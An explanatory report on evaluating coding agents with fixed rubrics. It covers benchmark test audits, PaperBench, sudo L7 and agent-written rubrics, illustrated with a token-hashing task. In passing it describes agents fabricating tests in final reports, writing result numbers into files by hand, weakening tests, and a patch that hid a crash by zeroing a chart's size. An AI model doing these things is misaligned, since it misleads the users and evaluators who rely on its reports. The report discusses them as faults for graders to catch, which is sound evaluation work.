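# Grading Coding Agents with a Fixed Rubric of Sub-Questions: What Such Rubrics Capture and What They Miss

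## Why coding agents are graded with lists of questions

A coding agent uses a large language model to work on a program largely on its own. It reads and edits files, runs commands, looks at the output and decides what to do next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier coding assistants mainly completed code or produced isolated snippets. An agent can inspect a project's whole repository, which holds its files and their history, and change many of those files. Companies and researchers grade this work to compare models, check whether a new version improves on the last and decide how much they can hand over. One way to grade it is with a *rubric*, a list of questions about an attempt at a task, which the evaluator fixes before grading any attempt.

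### What an attempt leaves behind

Suppose a web service gives each customer an API token, a long random string that the customer's programs send with every request to prove who they are. The service stores these tokens in its database as plain text, so anyone who steals a copy of the database can use them. The owners ask an agent to replace the stored tokens with secure hashes. A hash is the output of a one-way function. The service can hash an incoming token and compare the result with the stored hash, but a thief cannot recover the token from the hash. The task is invented but realistic. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) includes "Migrate these API tokens to secure hashes" among the sample requests for its benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents.

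An *attempt* is everything the agent produces in one run at the task. The *patch* is the set of code changes it makes to the repository, and the *transcript* is the record of its messages, its commands and their output. The attempt ends with a final report, in which the agent tells the user what it did. These parts can disagree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", when success depends only on whether the database contains a reservation. In the token task, the agent might tell the owners in its report that every existing token still works, even though the transcript contains no command that tried one.

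### Tests, overall judgements and rubrics

The usual way to grade a patch is to run tests, small programs that execute the code and compare the result with the expected result. For the token task, one test might send a request with a valid token and another a request with an invalid token.

An evaluator can also ask a grader for an *overall judgement*, without separate questions. The grader, who may be an experienced engineer or a language model, gives the whole attempt one grade or states a preference between two attempts. Many papers call this holistic scoring.

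The evaluator first looks for *decision points*, places in the task where a competent engineer must choose and where a wrong choice changes the result. One example is the choice of what to do with the old column of readable tokens. The evaluator turns each decision point into a *question* (many papers call it a criterion), usually one with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Is the database free of readable tokens once the migration is complete?" Each question has a *reference answer* that states what a correct choice looks like and which alternatives also count. Here, either deleting the old column or overwriting its contents would count. The *judge*, a person or a model, then answers every question about the attempt, and each answer is a *verdict*.

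Evaluators often combine these methods. According to Anthropic, evaluations of coding agents typically use tests to check correctness and a model with a rubric to assess code quality. Heiner and colleagues also give the test results to the judge as evidence, never as a score.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The best-known test-based benchmark is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It contains 2,294 tasks drawn from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that fixed a reported problem, or issue, and also changed the project's test files. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The evaluators apply the agent's patch and run two groups of tests: those that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and regression tests that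 passed both before and after. The attempt succeeds only if all of them pass. This report calls the developers' change the *reference patch*; other papers call it the gold patch.

This procedure is easy to repeat and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It also left plenty of room for progress at first, since the best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI then had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 it published the 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on that set had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to errors by the models.

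### What the audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they raised. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

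The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had what OpenAI called narrow tests, which enforce details of one solution and so reject others that work. One example is a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. In the issue, a user complains that pylint's diagram generator ignores type hints and asks for diagrams that show each variable's type. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention but the test file imports by name. An agent that fixes the diagrams with a function of any other name gets an import error. Jimenez and colleagues had foreseen this problem, and their appendix describes a filter meant to remove tasks whose tests call functions that first appear in the reference patch, because even a human developer could not guess such arbitrary names. The pylint task passed both that filter and the engineers' 2024 review.

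Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description leaves out. In one task from sympy, an algebra library, the developers had fixed three separate problems with one function in a single pull request. The task description covers only the last, a missing root of zero. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

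The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors chose because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests would be more common among such tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full 500, and the audit gives no figure for the 362 tasks outside the sample. The sample would also include few tasks with the opposite fault, a test too weak to catch a bad patch, because weak tests produce passes.

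Unfair tests can also affect some models' scores more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that the description did not call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which Django version had introduced that parameter. Passing such a task is better evidence of memory than of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

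OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the public tasks are broken, although the engineers saw only the flagged ones.

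The second audit also renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts", which attributes the sympy kind of mismatch to the description rather than the tests. It added two categories: misleading prompts, which point the agent towards the wrong behaviour, and low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share in the agents' review.

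### What better tests would leave open

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of coding benchmarks, trace much of the trouble to tests derived from a single reference patch. They argue that such tests are fair only if the task is specified so tightly that an agent has no real choice about how to do it, which is rare in real work. To fix some of this, they propose tests that accept many different solutions, for instance by checking general properties of the program's behaviour. But they also argue that tests of local behaviour give no information about design, such as whether the patch reuses existing code or fits the structure of the project.

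Some failures lie outside the code's behaviour. Heiner and colleagues describe a stock-alert dashboard that looks finished but gives the user no notice that every price is simulated. In the token task, an agent could switch the login code to hashes, pass both tests imagined above and leave the old column of readable tokens in place. A third test could catch that, but it is much harder to write a test for whether the agent discloses in its final report that the column is still there.

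Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, at 12 organisations, and 18 said they had no trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was really good. Some described tests that had become the standard only because they already existed. The sample is small and leans towards large technology companies, but the people in it have good reason to want a good measure.

An overall judgement avoids most of these faults, since a reader can accept an unexpected solution and notice a problem that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI cites its own GDPval benchmark, where trained reviewers grade whole solutions to tasks that experts wrote privately, but concedes that the method takes a lot of resources. A single grade also omits the reasons for a failure, which a rubric records one by one. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko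 and colleagues (2026) note that two patches can both fail a task while meeting different parts of its requirements, and that readers of an evaluation act on the reason for the failure.

### From classroom rubrics to coding agents

Rubrics come from education. Teaching guidance from East Carolina University distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score separate categories, from holistic rubrics, which use one scale of descriptions for the whole piece of work, and lists checklists as a third method. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models and adds the atomic rubric, in which every item is a minimal yes-or-no statement. Most rubrics for coding agents are atomic. Some education researchers would call them checklists, because they expect a rubric to also describe levels of performance, but the looser use of the word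 is established in AI research.

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to coding agents early on, in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They objected that a final success rate doesn't show what happened along the way. Their benchmark, DevAI, has 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, plus 125 optional preferences. The requirements depend on one another. For example, a task to produce images with hidden text first requires a working script, then images with the right resolution in the right folder, and then the word "FUTURE" in some of those images. Under the stricter of two counts, a requirement earns credit only if its prerequisites are also met. Three experts graded three agents of the time, all running on GPT-4o.

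| Agent | Tasks fully solved | Requirements met, with prerequisites | Requirements met, each taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 0 of 55 | 6.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-Pilot | 1 of 55 | 29.0% | 44.8% |
| OpenHands | 1 of 55 | 28.7% | 42.9% |

The three agents perform almost identically when graded on whole tasks, but MetaGPT is far behind the other two when graded on individual requirements. Developers need to know about this kind of difference.

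The same experiment shows that short questions alone do not make graders agree. After a first round of about 58 hours, pairs of experts differed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, and they needed another 28.5 hours of debate to reach a consensus. Zhuge and colleagues then had an agent judge the work. It matched the consensus about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a plain language model, and saved about 97% of the experts' time and cost. They acknowledge that the consensus is an imperfect standard, since the experts may have shared some errors.

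PaperBench followed in 2025 with expert-written rubrics for replicating AI research papers. In 2026 rubrics were applied to requests like the token task. Senior engineers wrote the 60 tasks and 1,287 criteria of sudo L7, while Gerek and colleagues had an agent write the rubric after exploring the repository. Both engineers and agents can make the mistake in the pylint task, called *over-specification*, by writing a question that requires one way of doing something the task leaves open. Such a question rejects good work just as a narrow test does.

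To build such a rubric, someone must find the decision points, write the questions and choose the rubric's *granularity*, meaning how finely it divides the task. Some questions may be *gating questions*, where a "no" from the judge fails the whole attempt. How much the score can show depends on its *repeatability*, or how closely scores agree when someone grades the same attempt again, and its *validity*, or how far the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from the score.

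## Finding the decision points in a task

An evaluator can find many of the decision points by working backwards from the outcome the user wants. The evaluator writes down that outcome, splits it into smaller outcomes that together make up the whole, and keeps splitting them until a judge could check each one directly.

For the token task, the outcome might be that the service identifies customers by hashes and nobody could log in with a stolen copy of its data. For that, the login code must compare hashes, customers' existing tokens must keep working, and no readable tokens may remain. The last condition needs to be split again because it is still too big to check in one go, since readable tokens could also be in a log file or an exported spreadsheet.

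### A tree for each research paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed this procedure for much bigger tasks. It gave agents 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and asked them to replicate the experiments from scratch, without access to the rubric or the original code.

Each rubric is a tree, and its top entry is the statement "The core contributions of the paper have been reproduced." The next level might have one entry for each contribution, and lower levels list specific outcomes, such as a particular model fine-tuned with the settings in the paper's appendix. An attempt that meets all the entries under another entry has also met that one, so the judge grades only the leaves, the entries with nothing beneath them. Starace and colleagues kept dividing entries until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes.

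The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves. The smallest tree has 69 and the largest has 1,963. In the largest, 1,815 leaves concern whether particular runs of the code took place. One correct script could satisfy hundreds of those, so the number of leaves is a poor measure of the number of decisions.

Each rubric took several weeks to produce. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's original authors then checked it. The team had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who agreed to help. These authors could settle points that their papers left unclear, and the agents received the clarifications along with the paper. Even so, Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. DevAI, the benchmark by Zhuge and colleagues, links each requirement to its prerequisites, while in PaperBench only the order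 of the leaves suggests which ones depend on earlier ones.

### What the judge needs to see

There are three types of leaf, and the judge receives different files for each.

| Type of leaf | What must be true | What the judge sees, besides the documentation and the main script | Number of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement something correctly | Source code | 3,674 |
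| Execution | A particular run took place | Source code and the log of the run | 4,076 |
| Result match | The output supports a finding of the paper | The log and the output files, but no source code | 566 |

One paper is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget during further training. A code leaf in its rubric requires code to generate and score a model's predictions on a certain dataset. An execution leaf requires the agent's script to have tested a simplified version of the forecasting method in every setup and recorded the scores. A result leaf requires those scores to show that the simplification makes the forecasts worse.

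In principle, a rubric could use only one type of leaf. Result leaves would be enough because replication means matching the results, but an agent whose correct code crashed at the end would get no credit. Code leaves would also be enough if the judge could be certain the code was correct, because correct code produces the right results when it runs. Starace and colleagues concluded that in practice nobody can be certain of this just by reading the code, so they copy the agent's work to a fresh machine and run its main script there. This also separates real output from numbers the agent wrote into its files by hand.

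PaperBench also has a variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run and grades only the code leaves, cutting the cost of grading by about 85%. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and the correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48. The code-only score therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score (0.48² ≈ 0.23), even though code leaves count towards both. The correlation comes from one model of late 2024 and may be higher for newer agents that test their code more thoroughly.

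The same problem could easily arise in the token task. If the migration script included a stray line break when it hashed each stored token, the code would look right to most readers, but no customer could log in.

### Letting a program do the checking

If someone has to run the code anyway, a program can do some of the checking. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits 46 long tasks into subtasks that a program checks once the agent has finished. Some checks are yes-or-no, such as whether a service responds on the right port. Others measure how close the agent came to a target figure, or how many levels of a game it won. Most of the credit depends on hidden cases with harder inputs than the agent saw, such as files with renamed fields or missing values.

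Partial credit gives much more information than a pass rate. Of the benchmark's 782 runs by 17 models, only 50 earned at least 95% of the available credit, 491 earned between 5% and 95%, and 241 earned almost none. A pass-or-fail grade would have treated the last two groups the same. In 14 runs, the agent stopped with time to spare after earning at least 75% of the credit, although some hidden checks still failed.

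A fixed program applies the same standard to every attempt, but it can only check what someone has managed to express as a condition on files, outputs and running services.

Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran into other difficulties with *DOGBENCH*, which grades agents that write documentation for software users. They tried two designs before settling on rubrics. In the first, they generated comprehension questions from the developers' change and checked whether another agent could answer them from the new documentation. The questions were often too broad, covering pages outside the agent's patch, or too focused on technical details that had little to do with readers' goals.

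The second design turned the documentation into executable tests. This worked well for step-by-step instructions, but when a test failed, it was hard to tell whether the cause was an older page, the test environment or a mistaken assumption in the test. In both designs, an agent could lose credit for something outside its control. An evaluator should watch for the same fault when choosing decision points for a rubric.

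### Decision points that the request doesn't reveal

Breaking down the outcome produces only the decision points that the evaluator can foresee. For instance, the request to hash the tokens doesn't mention a log file, and an evaluator who doesn't know the codebase may never think of one. Several groups therefore start from what happened when agents attempted the work.

Every task in sudo L7 began with a failure by a leading model, and a senior engineer built the request and the rubric around it. Heiner and colleagues then ran several agents on each task many times, partly to check that the rubric covered the range of responses and that the difficulty wasn't peculiar to one agent. About a quarter of the criteria cover what they call "dodged bullets", which are plausible mistakes that a good attempt avoids, such as breaking a neighbouring feature. In ten of the tasks, the request contains a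 false premise that the agent should challenge.

This is a good way to find questions that current agents get wrong, but the failures of current models are a biased sample. Agents will probably look worse on such tasks than on ordinary work, and a mistake that only later models make won't be on the list.

To find decision points, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, look for forks. Two attempts at the same task often start alike and then diverge. If one passes and the other fails, the fork may be a decision point. Forks also occur within a single attempt, when the agent tries one approach, sees it fail and switches to another. In one case, an agent was changing a documentation command in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, to show a placeholder when information was missing. It first added the placeholder to shared helper functions, which broke existing tests that expected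 the functions' old output. It then moved the placeholder to the code that displays the documentation, and all the tests passed.

A model proposed 4,657 forks from records of software engineering and machine-learning research. Only 502 passed the checks and became TASTE-BENCH, a benchmark in which a model sees the work up to the fork and has to pick the better direction. The rules for rejecting a fork would also help someone writing a rubric. Pan and colleagues reject a fork if the outcome was mainly due to a typo, a crash or luck, or if nobody could have identified the better option without hindsight. They also require that a competent engineer might really have chosen either option. They rejected one fork because the supposedly worse option had looked better on all the evidence at the time, and lost only because it later hit a time limit that the task had never mentioned.

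The 14 models tested scored an average of 62.3% on decision points where the deciding fact was already visible, but only 21.0% where it emerged after further work. (A model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.) An evaluator who lists decision points from the request alone may well miss the ones that depend on later evidence, so there is good reason to look at finished attempts.

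A fork shows where a question might be needed, but its outcome doesn't establish the right answer. For the 390 engineering questions in TASTE-BENCH, outcomes come from SWE-Bench Pro's tests, whose faults OpenAI's second audit exposed. One fork comes from Element Web, a chat program, where the agent had to make five sign-in settings available exactly as received. One attempt copied the five settings and passed. The other provided the whole block of data containing them and failed, because the block also included a status marker and the hidden test required an exact match. A reviewer could reasonably call this a minor flaw. Two people reviewed 100 of the questions and agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of their 172 clear judgements. But they had already seen summaries of the outcomes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the tests were fair.

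Liu and colleagues allow for this problem. A model compares several agents' documentation to find differences that the draft rubric doesn't cover, then goes back to its research on the repository to decide whether each difference matters to readers. It also notes any needs that none of the attempts met. Without that last step, the comparison would miss mistakes that every agent made, such as leaving readable tokens in the log file, because the attempts wouldn't differ on those points.

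A single successful attempt can also reveal a decisive step. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) replays such an attempt and reruns the tests after each code change until they first pass. The step where they pass predicts which models, fresh from their initial training, are worth developing into coding agents better than an average over all the steps does. It is less suitable for building a rubric, because other decisions can come before or after it. In the token task, the tests might first pass when the agent switches the login code to hashes, after it has chosen the hash function but possibly before it has dealt with the old column.

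### Asking the people who know the project

A project's maintainers already know many of its decision points. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which the maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their standards for accepting code into criteria. Each of them spent more than 40 hours per task.

Experts tend to leave obvious things unsaid, though. Liu and colleagues had models write rubrics and compared them with criteria that project maintainers wrote without seeing the models' versions. The generated rubrics covered 220 of the maintainers' 242 criteria. They also included 137 criteria that the maintainers didn't list, 76 of which were routine checks that reviewers often don't bother to write down, such as a safeguard against made-up content. Models have improved at this work since early 2025, when Starace and colleagues found that the best available models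 couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish. But the rubrics in Liu and colleagues' study still missed or contradicted 22 of the maintainers' criteria, so an evaluator who can get an expert's list should use it alongside a generated one.

Another way to spot gaps in a draft is to sort its questions by stage of work. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, did this with 1,891 questions that models had generated for 500 tasks. Of these questions, 22.5% concerned diagnosis of the problem, 48.2% implementation, 29.0% validation, where the agent checks its own work, and 0.3% anything else. The balance varied a lot between tasks, and in 89.2% of them one stage carried more than half of the total weight. That can be reasonable, since some bugs are hard to find but easy to fix.

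Other rubrics needn't match these proportions. The questions were meant to predict from an unfinished attempt whether the final patch would pass its tests, so there was no final report to ask about. The rubrics of Heiner and colleagues apply to finished attempts and have a much wider scope. They include 160 criteria on communication, 90 on truthful reporting, and 182 on what they call thought partnership, which includes pointing out a risk the user didn't mention.

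### Eight questions for the token task

Suppose the web service also has an admin page that displays customers' tokens, a log that records them and a nightly job that exports them to another system. The request doesn't mention any of these. The methods above could then lead to these eight questions.

| | Question | A wrong choice | Where the judge looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Is the hash suited to random tokens that the service must look up on each request? | A slow hash designed for passwords | Source code |
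| Q2 | Do existing tokens still work? | Hashing only new tokens | A request with a token from before the migration |
| Q3 | Does the migration remove the plain text? | Leaving the old column in place | The migration script and the database after it has run |
| Q4 | Can the owners deploy the change without an outage? | Deleting the old column while running code still needs it | The migration script and the order of its steps |
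| Q5 | Did the agent find the other readers of the plain text (admin page, log, export job)? | Changing only the login code | Every place in the repository that uses the tokens |
| Q6 | Does authentication work when the judge runs it? | Relying on code that nobody has run | Requests with valid and invalid tokens |
| Q7 | Did the agent warn the user that the change is irreversible? | Deleting the tokens without comment | The final report |
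| Q8 | Is the report truthful about what the agent tested? | Reporting a check that never took place | The final report and the transcript |

Q2, Q3 and Q6 come straight from breaking down the outcome. Q2 and Q6 are separate because a login that works for new tokens can still fail for old ones. The migration can prevent this by hashing all the old tokens, which the service still has in plain text.

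Q1 takes some expertise. People choose passwords that are easy to guess, so engineers protect them with slow hash functions such as bcrypt, which mix a different random value, or salt, into each hash. A long random token is practically impossible to guess, so a slow hash only delays every request. The salt also prevents the service from hashing an incoming token once and looking up the result. Unless the service has some other way to find the right row, it must try the stored hashes one by one. A fast function without a salt, such as SHA-256, avoids both problems. An evaluator who knows only about passwords might well mark the better choice as a mistake.

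Comparing attempts would reveal a decision like Q4. Large services usually run several copies of their code, and during an update old and new copies run side by side. If the migration deletes the readable tokens straight away, the old copies can't recognise any customers. A more careful agent adds the hashes first, switches the code over and leaves the deletion for a later step. This partly conflicts with Q3, because the plain text stays in the database for a while. The evaluator has to notice the conflict at this stage, or a careful attempt will lose credit on Q3 for doing what Q4 requires.

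Q5 is what Heiner and colleagues call a dodged bullet. If the agent changes only the login code, the admin page and the export job will break as soon as the old column is gone. The problem with the log is worse because nothing appears to break. Customers' programs still send their tokens in readable form, so the log keeps recording tokens that a thief could use.

The last two questions are not about the code. Q7 is there because the owners should know before they run the migration that it can't be undone. Hashing is one-way, so once the plain text is gone, the owners can't return to the old version of the service or remind a customer what their token was. For Q8, the judge has to compare the report with the transcript and answer no if the agent made up a check, even if every token works.

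## Writing the questions and their reference answers

The eight questions in the table are still too short for a judge to use. Q1, for example, asks whether the hash is "suited" to random tokens, and two judges could easily disagree about bcrypt. A usable question concerns one property of the attempt and leads both judges to the same evidence. Its reference answer has to cover the choices that fail as well as those that pass.

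### One property, with enough detail to judge it

Under the rubric-writing guidelines in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, a single question should not ask whether an answer identifies the god of war as Ares and also names his parents. The guidelines split this question in two because an answer that gets only one part right has no correct verdict. The question "Does the agent hash the tokens and delete the plain text?" has the same problem.

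Splitting questions too finely can penalize an agent twice for one mistake. Suppose one question is whether the login code hashes the incoming token, and another is whether it compares that hash with the stored one. An agent that misses the first can't pass the second. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on the design of software specifications, avoids this by requiring that an agent be able to get each item right independently of the others.

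The judge also shouldn't have to work out the answer. Under the guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a question about whether a response mentions Canada's capital must include the name Ottawa. If several answers are right, the question should list them all, such as the three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. An evaluator can rarely list every correct way to write a program, so the reference answer needs a rule that also covers solutions the evaluator didn't anticipate.

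Such a rule can even make a vague word acceptable. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats subjective wording as a fault only if the rubric gives the judge nothing concrete to interpret it by. Asking for a "clear and sufficiently detailed" summary is a fault by this standard, but "clear" is acceptable if the rubric adds a rule, such as that the text must define the term and give one example. Q1 can therefore keep the word "suited" if its reference answer explains which hashes count as suited.

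### A question that accepts several solutions

Heiner and colleagues keep the real questions of sudo L7 private, but they wrote an extra one to show the format. It concerns webhooks, the automatic messages that one company's server sends to another's when something happens, such as a payment. The receiving server replies with code 200 if it succeeded, and after an error code the sender usually tries again. In the example task, the user wants the server to reply with 200 even when it has failed to process a message, so that partners stop resending it.

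The danger is that the partner then treats the message as delivered, so if the server hasn't kept a copy, the message is lost. The attempt passes if the agent prevents failed messages from being lost, or if it does what the user asked but warns that this can lose them permanently. In a note for the judge, Heiner and colleagues list three designs that qualify: saving the message before replying with 200, putting it in an internal queue for another try, or continuing to reply with an error code. They also tell the judge to "Judge the outcome, not the route." The attempt fails if the server replies with 200 without a durable copy and the agent doesn't mention that messages can be lost.

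The question follows the one-property rule despite the "or", because both halves protect the user from losing messages without knowing it. The third design also goes against the request, which a separate question would have to cover. A judge could still reasonably wonder whether a warning in a code comment counts. Nearly all the benchmark's questions have a note of this kind, and the task's author also gives the judge background on the repository, with references to particular files and lines.

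Q1 of the token task looks like this in the same format:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the hash suited to random tokens that the service must look up on each request? |
| Expected choice | A fast hash function that always gives the same output for the same token, such as SHA-256, so that the service can hash an incoming token and find its row directly |
| Also passes | A keyed hash such as HMAC-SHA-256, if the service uses the same secret key for every token; a slow salted hash such as bcrypt, if a separate identifier finds the row first |
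| Fails | A slow salted hash without such an identifier, so that the service must try the rows one by one; MD5; encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse |
| Evidence | The code that hashes a token and the database query that looks it up |

The identifier in the third row has to be something that customers' programs already send, because existing tokens must keep working (Q2). It could be a customer number or the first eight characters of the token, which the service would store in readable form. Storing eight characters is harmless if the rest of the token is long. But a strict judge might then answer no to Q3, which asks whether the migration removes the plain text, so the reference answer to Q3 must say that a short prefix is allowed.

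MD5, an old hash function, is a borderline case. The practical attacks on it find two inputs with the same output, but they don't recover a long random token from its hash. Still, the owners asked for secure hashes, and most reviewers would ask for MD5 to be replaced. Since engineers could disagree about this, the evaluator has good reason to decide it before a judge has to.

### Over-specification

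Suppose the service's developers had already done this migration, using SHA-256 and a new column called `token_hash`. An evaluator reading their patch could easily write "Does the agent store SHA-256 hashes in a `token_hash` column?" Judges would easily agree on the verdict, but the question is over-specified because an agent that used HMAC-SHA-256 or overwrote the old column would fail, although both are good solutions. A reference patch shows that one solution works, but not which of its details matter.

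*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents an example rubric that also makes this mistake. The rubric is for a C++ bug at Google, where a program reads a variable before it has been given a value. It requires the right initial value, which follows from the bug, but it also requires a particular syntax that sets the value where the variable is declared. Setting the same value in the class's constructors would fix the bug as well. A team may have good reasons to prefer one syntax, but that preference is a house rule, and the agent should be able to find it in the request or the repository.

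One remedy is to write down two or three different solutions that a competent engineer might choose and check every question against them. Another, used in *SLR-Eval*, is to take questions from experts' discussions of real proposals, and to turn a suggested change into a question only if the experts settled on it.

### Fixing the rubric in advance

An evaluator who writes the questions after reading the attempts may tailor them, even unintentionally, to a solution that looks good. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 109 tasks from recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. To prevent such tailoring, a model writes a weighted rubric for each task before it sees any attempt. The model may consult the reference patch to learn what the recorded solution does, but its questions must be about behaviour, so that an agent can use different helper functions or a different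 structure. A judge then applies the rubric unchanged to every agent's final code.

Using the same questions for every agent makes scores comparable, but it also repeats any mistakes in the questions across all the grades. When Wu and colleagues graded the reference patches with their rubrics, only 73 of the 93 available patches reached the pass mark. About 35% of the goals that the patches missed were about process, such as finding the cause before editing or explaining the change to the user. A patch can't show either of these, so no agent could earn that credit. Wu and colleagues point out that this fault affects all agents alike. The ranking is therefore preserved, but every agent's score is too low.

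Some faults in a rubric are hard to see until there are attempts to grade. In an example from *RubricCraft* (2026), a user requests a column of totals in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the other sheets. The rubric's questions are whether the column exists, whether each total is correct and whether the other sheets are unmodified. One attempt passes every question even though it pastes in the totals as fixed numbers, which won't update when the sales figures change. Another attempt writes proper formulas but restyles a header on a different sheet, and judges may disagree about whether that counts as a modification.

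*RubricBench* (2026) has its annotators write their questions without seeing any response. A reasonable compromise is to run some trial attempts, as Heiner and colleagues did, correct the rubric, and then freeze it before the graded attempts. Ideally, the trials would use different agents from those being compared, because otherwise the rubric will best fit the habits of the agents it was tested on.

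The rubric should also stay hidden from the agent. Q5, for example, tests whether the agent can find the admin page, the log and the export job, and its text names all three. In sudo L7, the rubric enters the agent's working environment only after the agent has finished. Because the agent can't see the rubric, the evaluator must ask only for things that a competent engineer could infer. *RubricBench* gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which obviously needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them. Similarly, the token rubric can require a warning that the migration is irreversible, but not a particular column name.

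### Questions written by experts

Many of these judgements depend on experience. An engineer who has stored tokens before knows about the problem with bcrypt and knows which alternatives a colleague might defend. The engineers who write tasks for sudo L7 include a principal engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and staff engineers from Google, Meta and GitHub. Each is responsible for a task's request, questions and background notes for the judge. One of the project's strongest engineers then reviews the task, and a more senior reviewer joins in if the two can't agree.

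Expert work is slow, as PaperBench and FrontierCode found, so some projects have models write the first draft. For *SLR-Eval*, models draft and organise the questions, and researchers make the final decision on every question and weight.

### Questions written by an agent

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent write the whole rubric. They wanted to pick the best of 16 patches for the same task without running any tests. The agent receives the task description and a copy of the repository from before the developers' fix, but no reference patch, hidden tests or version history. It has up to 30 turns to search the code, read the relevant files and write a file of questions. Each question has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must-have). If a program can't read the file, the rubric is invalid.

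The agent has to write four kinds of question. The examples below are from its rubric for a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, where saving a figure with a smaller inset chart could crash the program.

| Kind | What the questions cover | Number per rubric | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| File change | Whether the edits are local, minimal and sufficient | 4–8 | The fix stays within one named method |
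| Spec alignment | Whether the patch does what the description asks | 3–6 | The code from the bug report no longer crashes |
| Integrity | Whether the patch avoids cheating and needless disruption | 3–6 | The patch doesn't weaken or skip existing tests |
| Runtime | Whether the code implies the right behaviour when it runs | 3–6 | The inset keeps its position and size |

The last example proved useful for one patch, which stopped the crash by giving the inset a size of zero. The patch passed all the developers' tests, but the program then ignored the inset when it laid out the saved figure.

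The same rubric also has some of the faults described above. Three of its 22 questions ask whether the patch sets the variable `self.figure` before a certain call, so a patch that fixed the crash another way would lose credit on all three. In a rubric for Django, the agent required the changes to be confined to lines 1218–1230 of one file. It did not get this range from a reference patch, so presumably it had worked out its own solution and described that. Raghavendra and colleagues list "Over-Specified Fix" as a type of low-value question.

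Questions written after reading the repository are easier to judge, but not always fairer. For a bug in a parser, a model given only the description generated a question about whether the patch targets the code for comparison operators without touching other operators. After exploring the repository, the agent generated a question about whether the patch adds a method called `visit_Compare` to a particular class. A judge can check the second question easily, but a patch that fixed the bug by handling comparisons elsewhere would fail it.

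Gerek and colleagues adapted the method ten months later. They wanted the score to measure how much of a task a patch completes, so they needed questions that any correct patch could pass. They kept the weights and the four kinds of question but gave the agent new instructions. It now works like this:

1. The agent receives the task description, a copy of the repository without its history, the instructions and a target number of questions. The target depends on the length of the reference patch, which the agent never sees.
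2. It reads the relevant code and thinks through what a solution would need, without writing one.
3. It writes the questions and gives each a kind and a weight. The judge will see only the description and the patch, so those two texts must be enough to answer every question.
4. It checks that a program can read the file and submits it.

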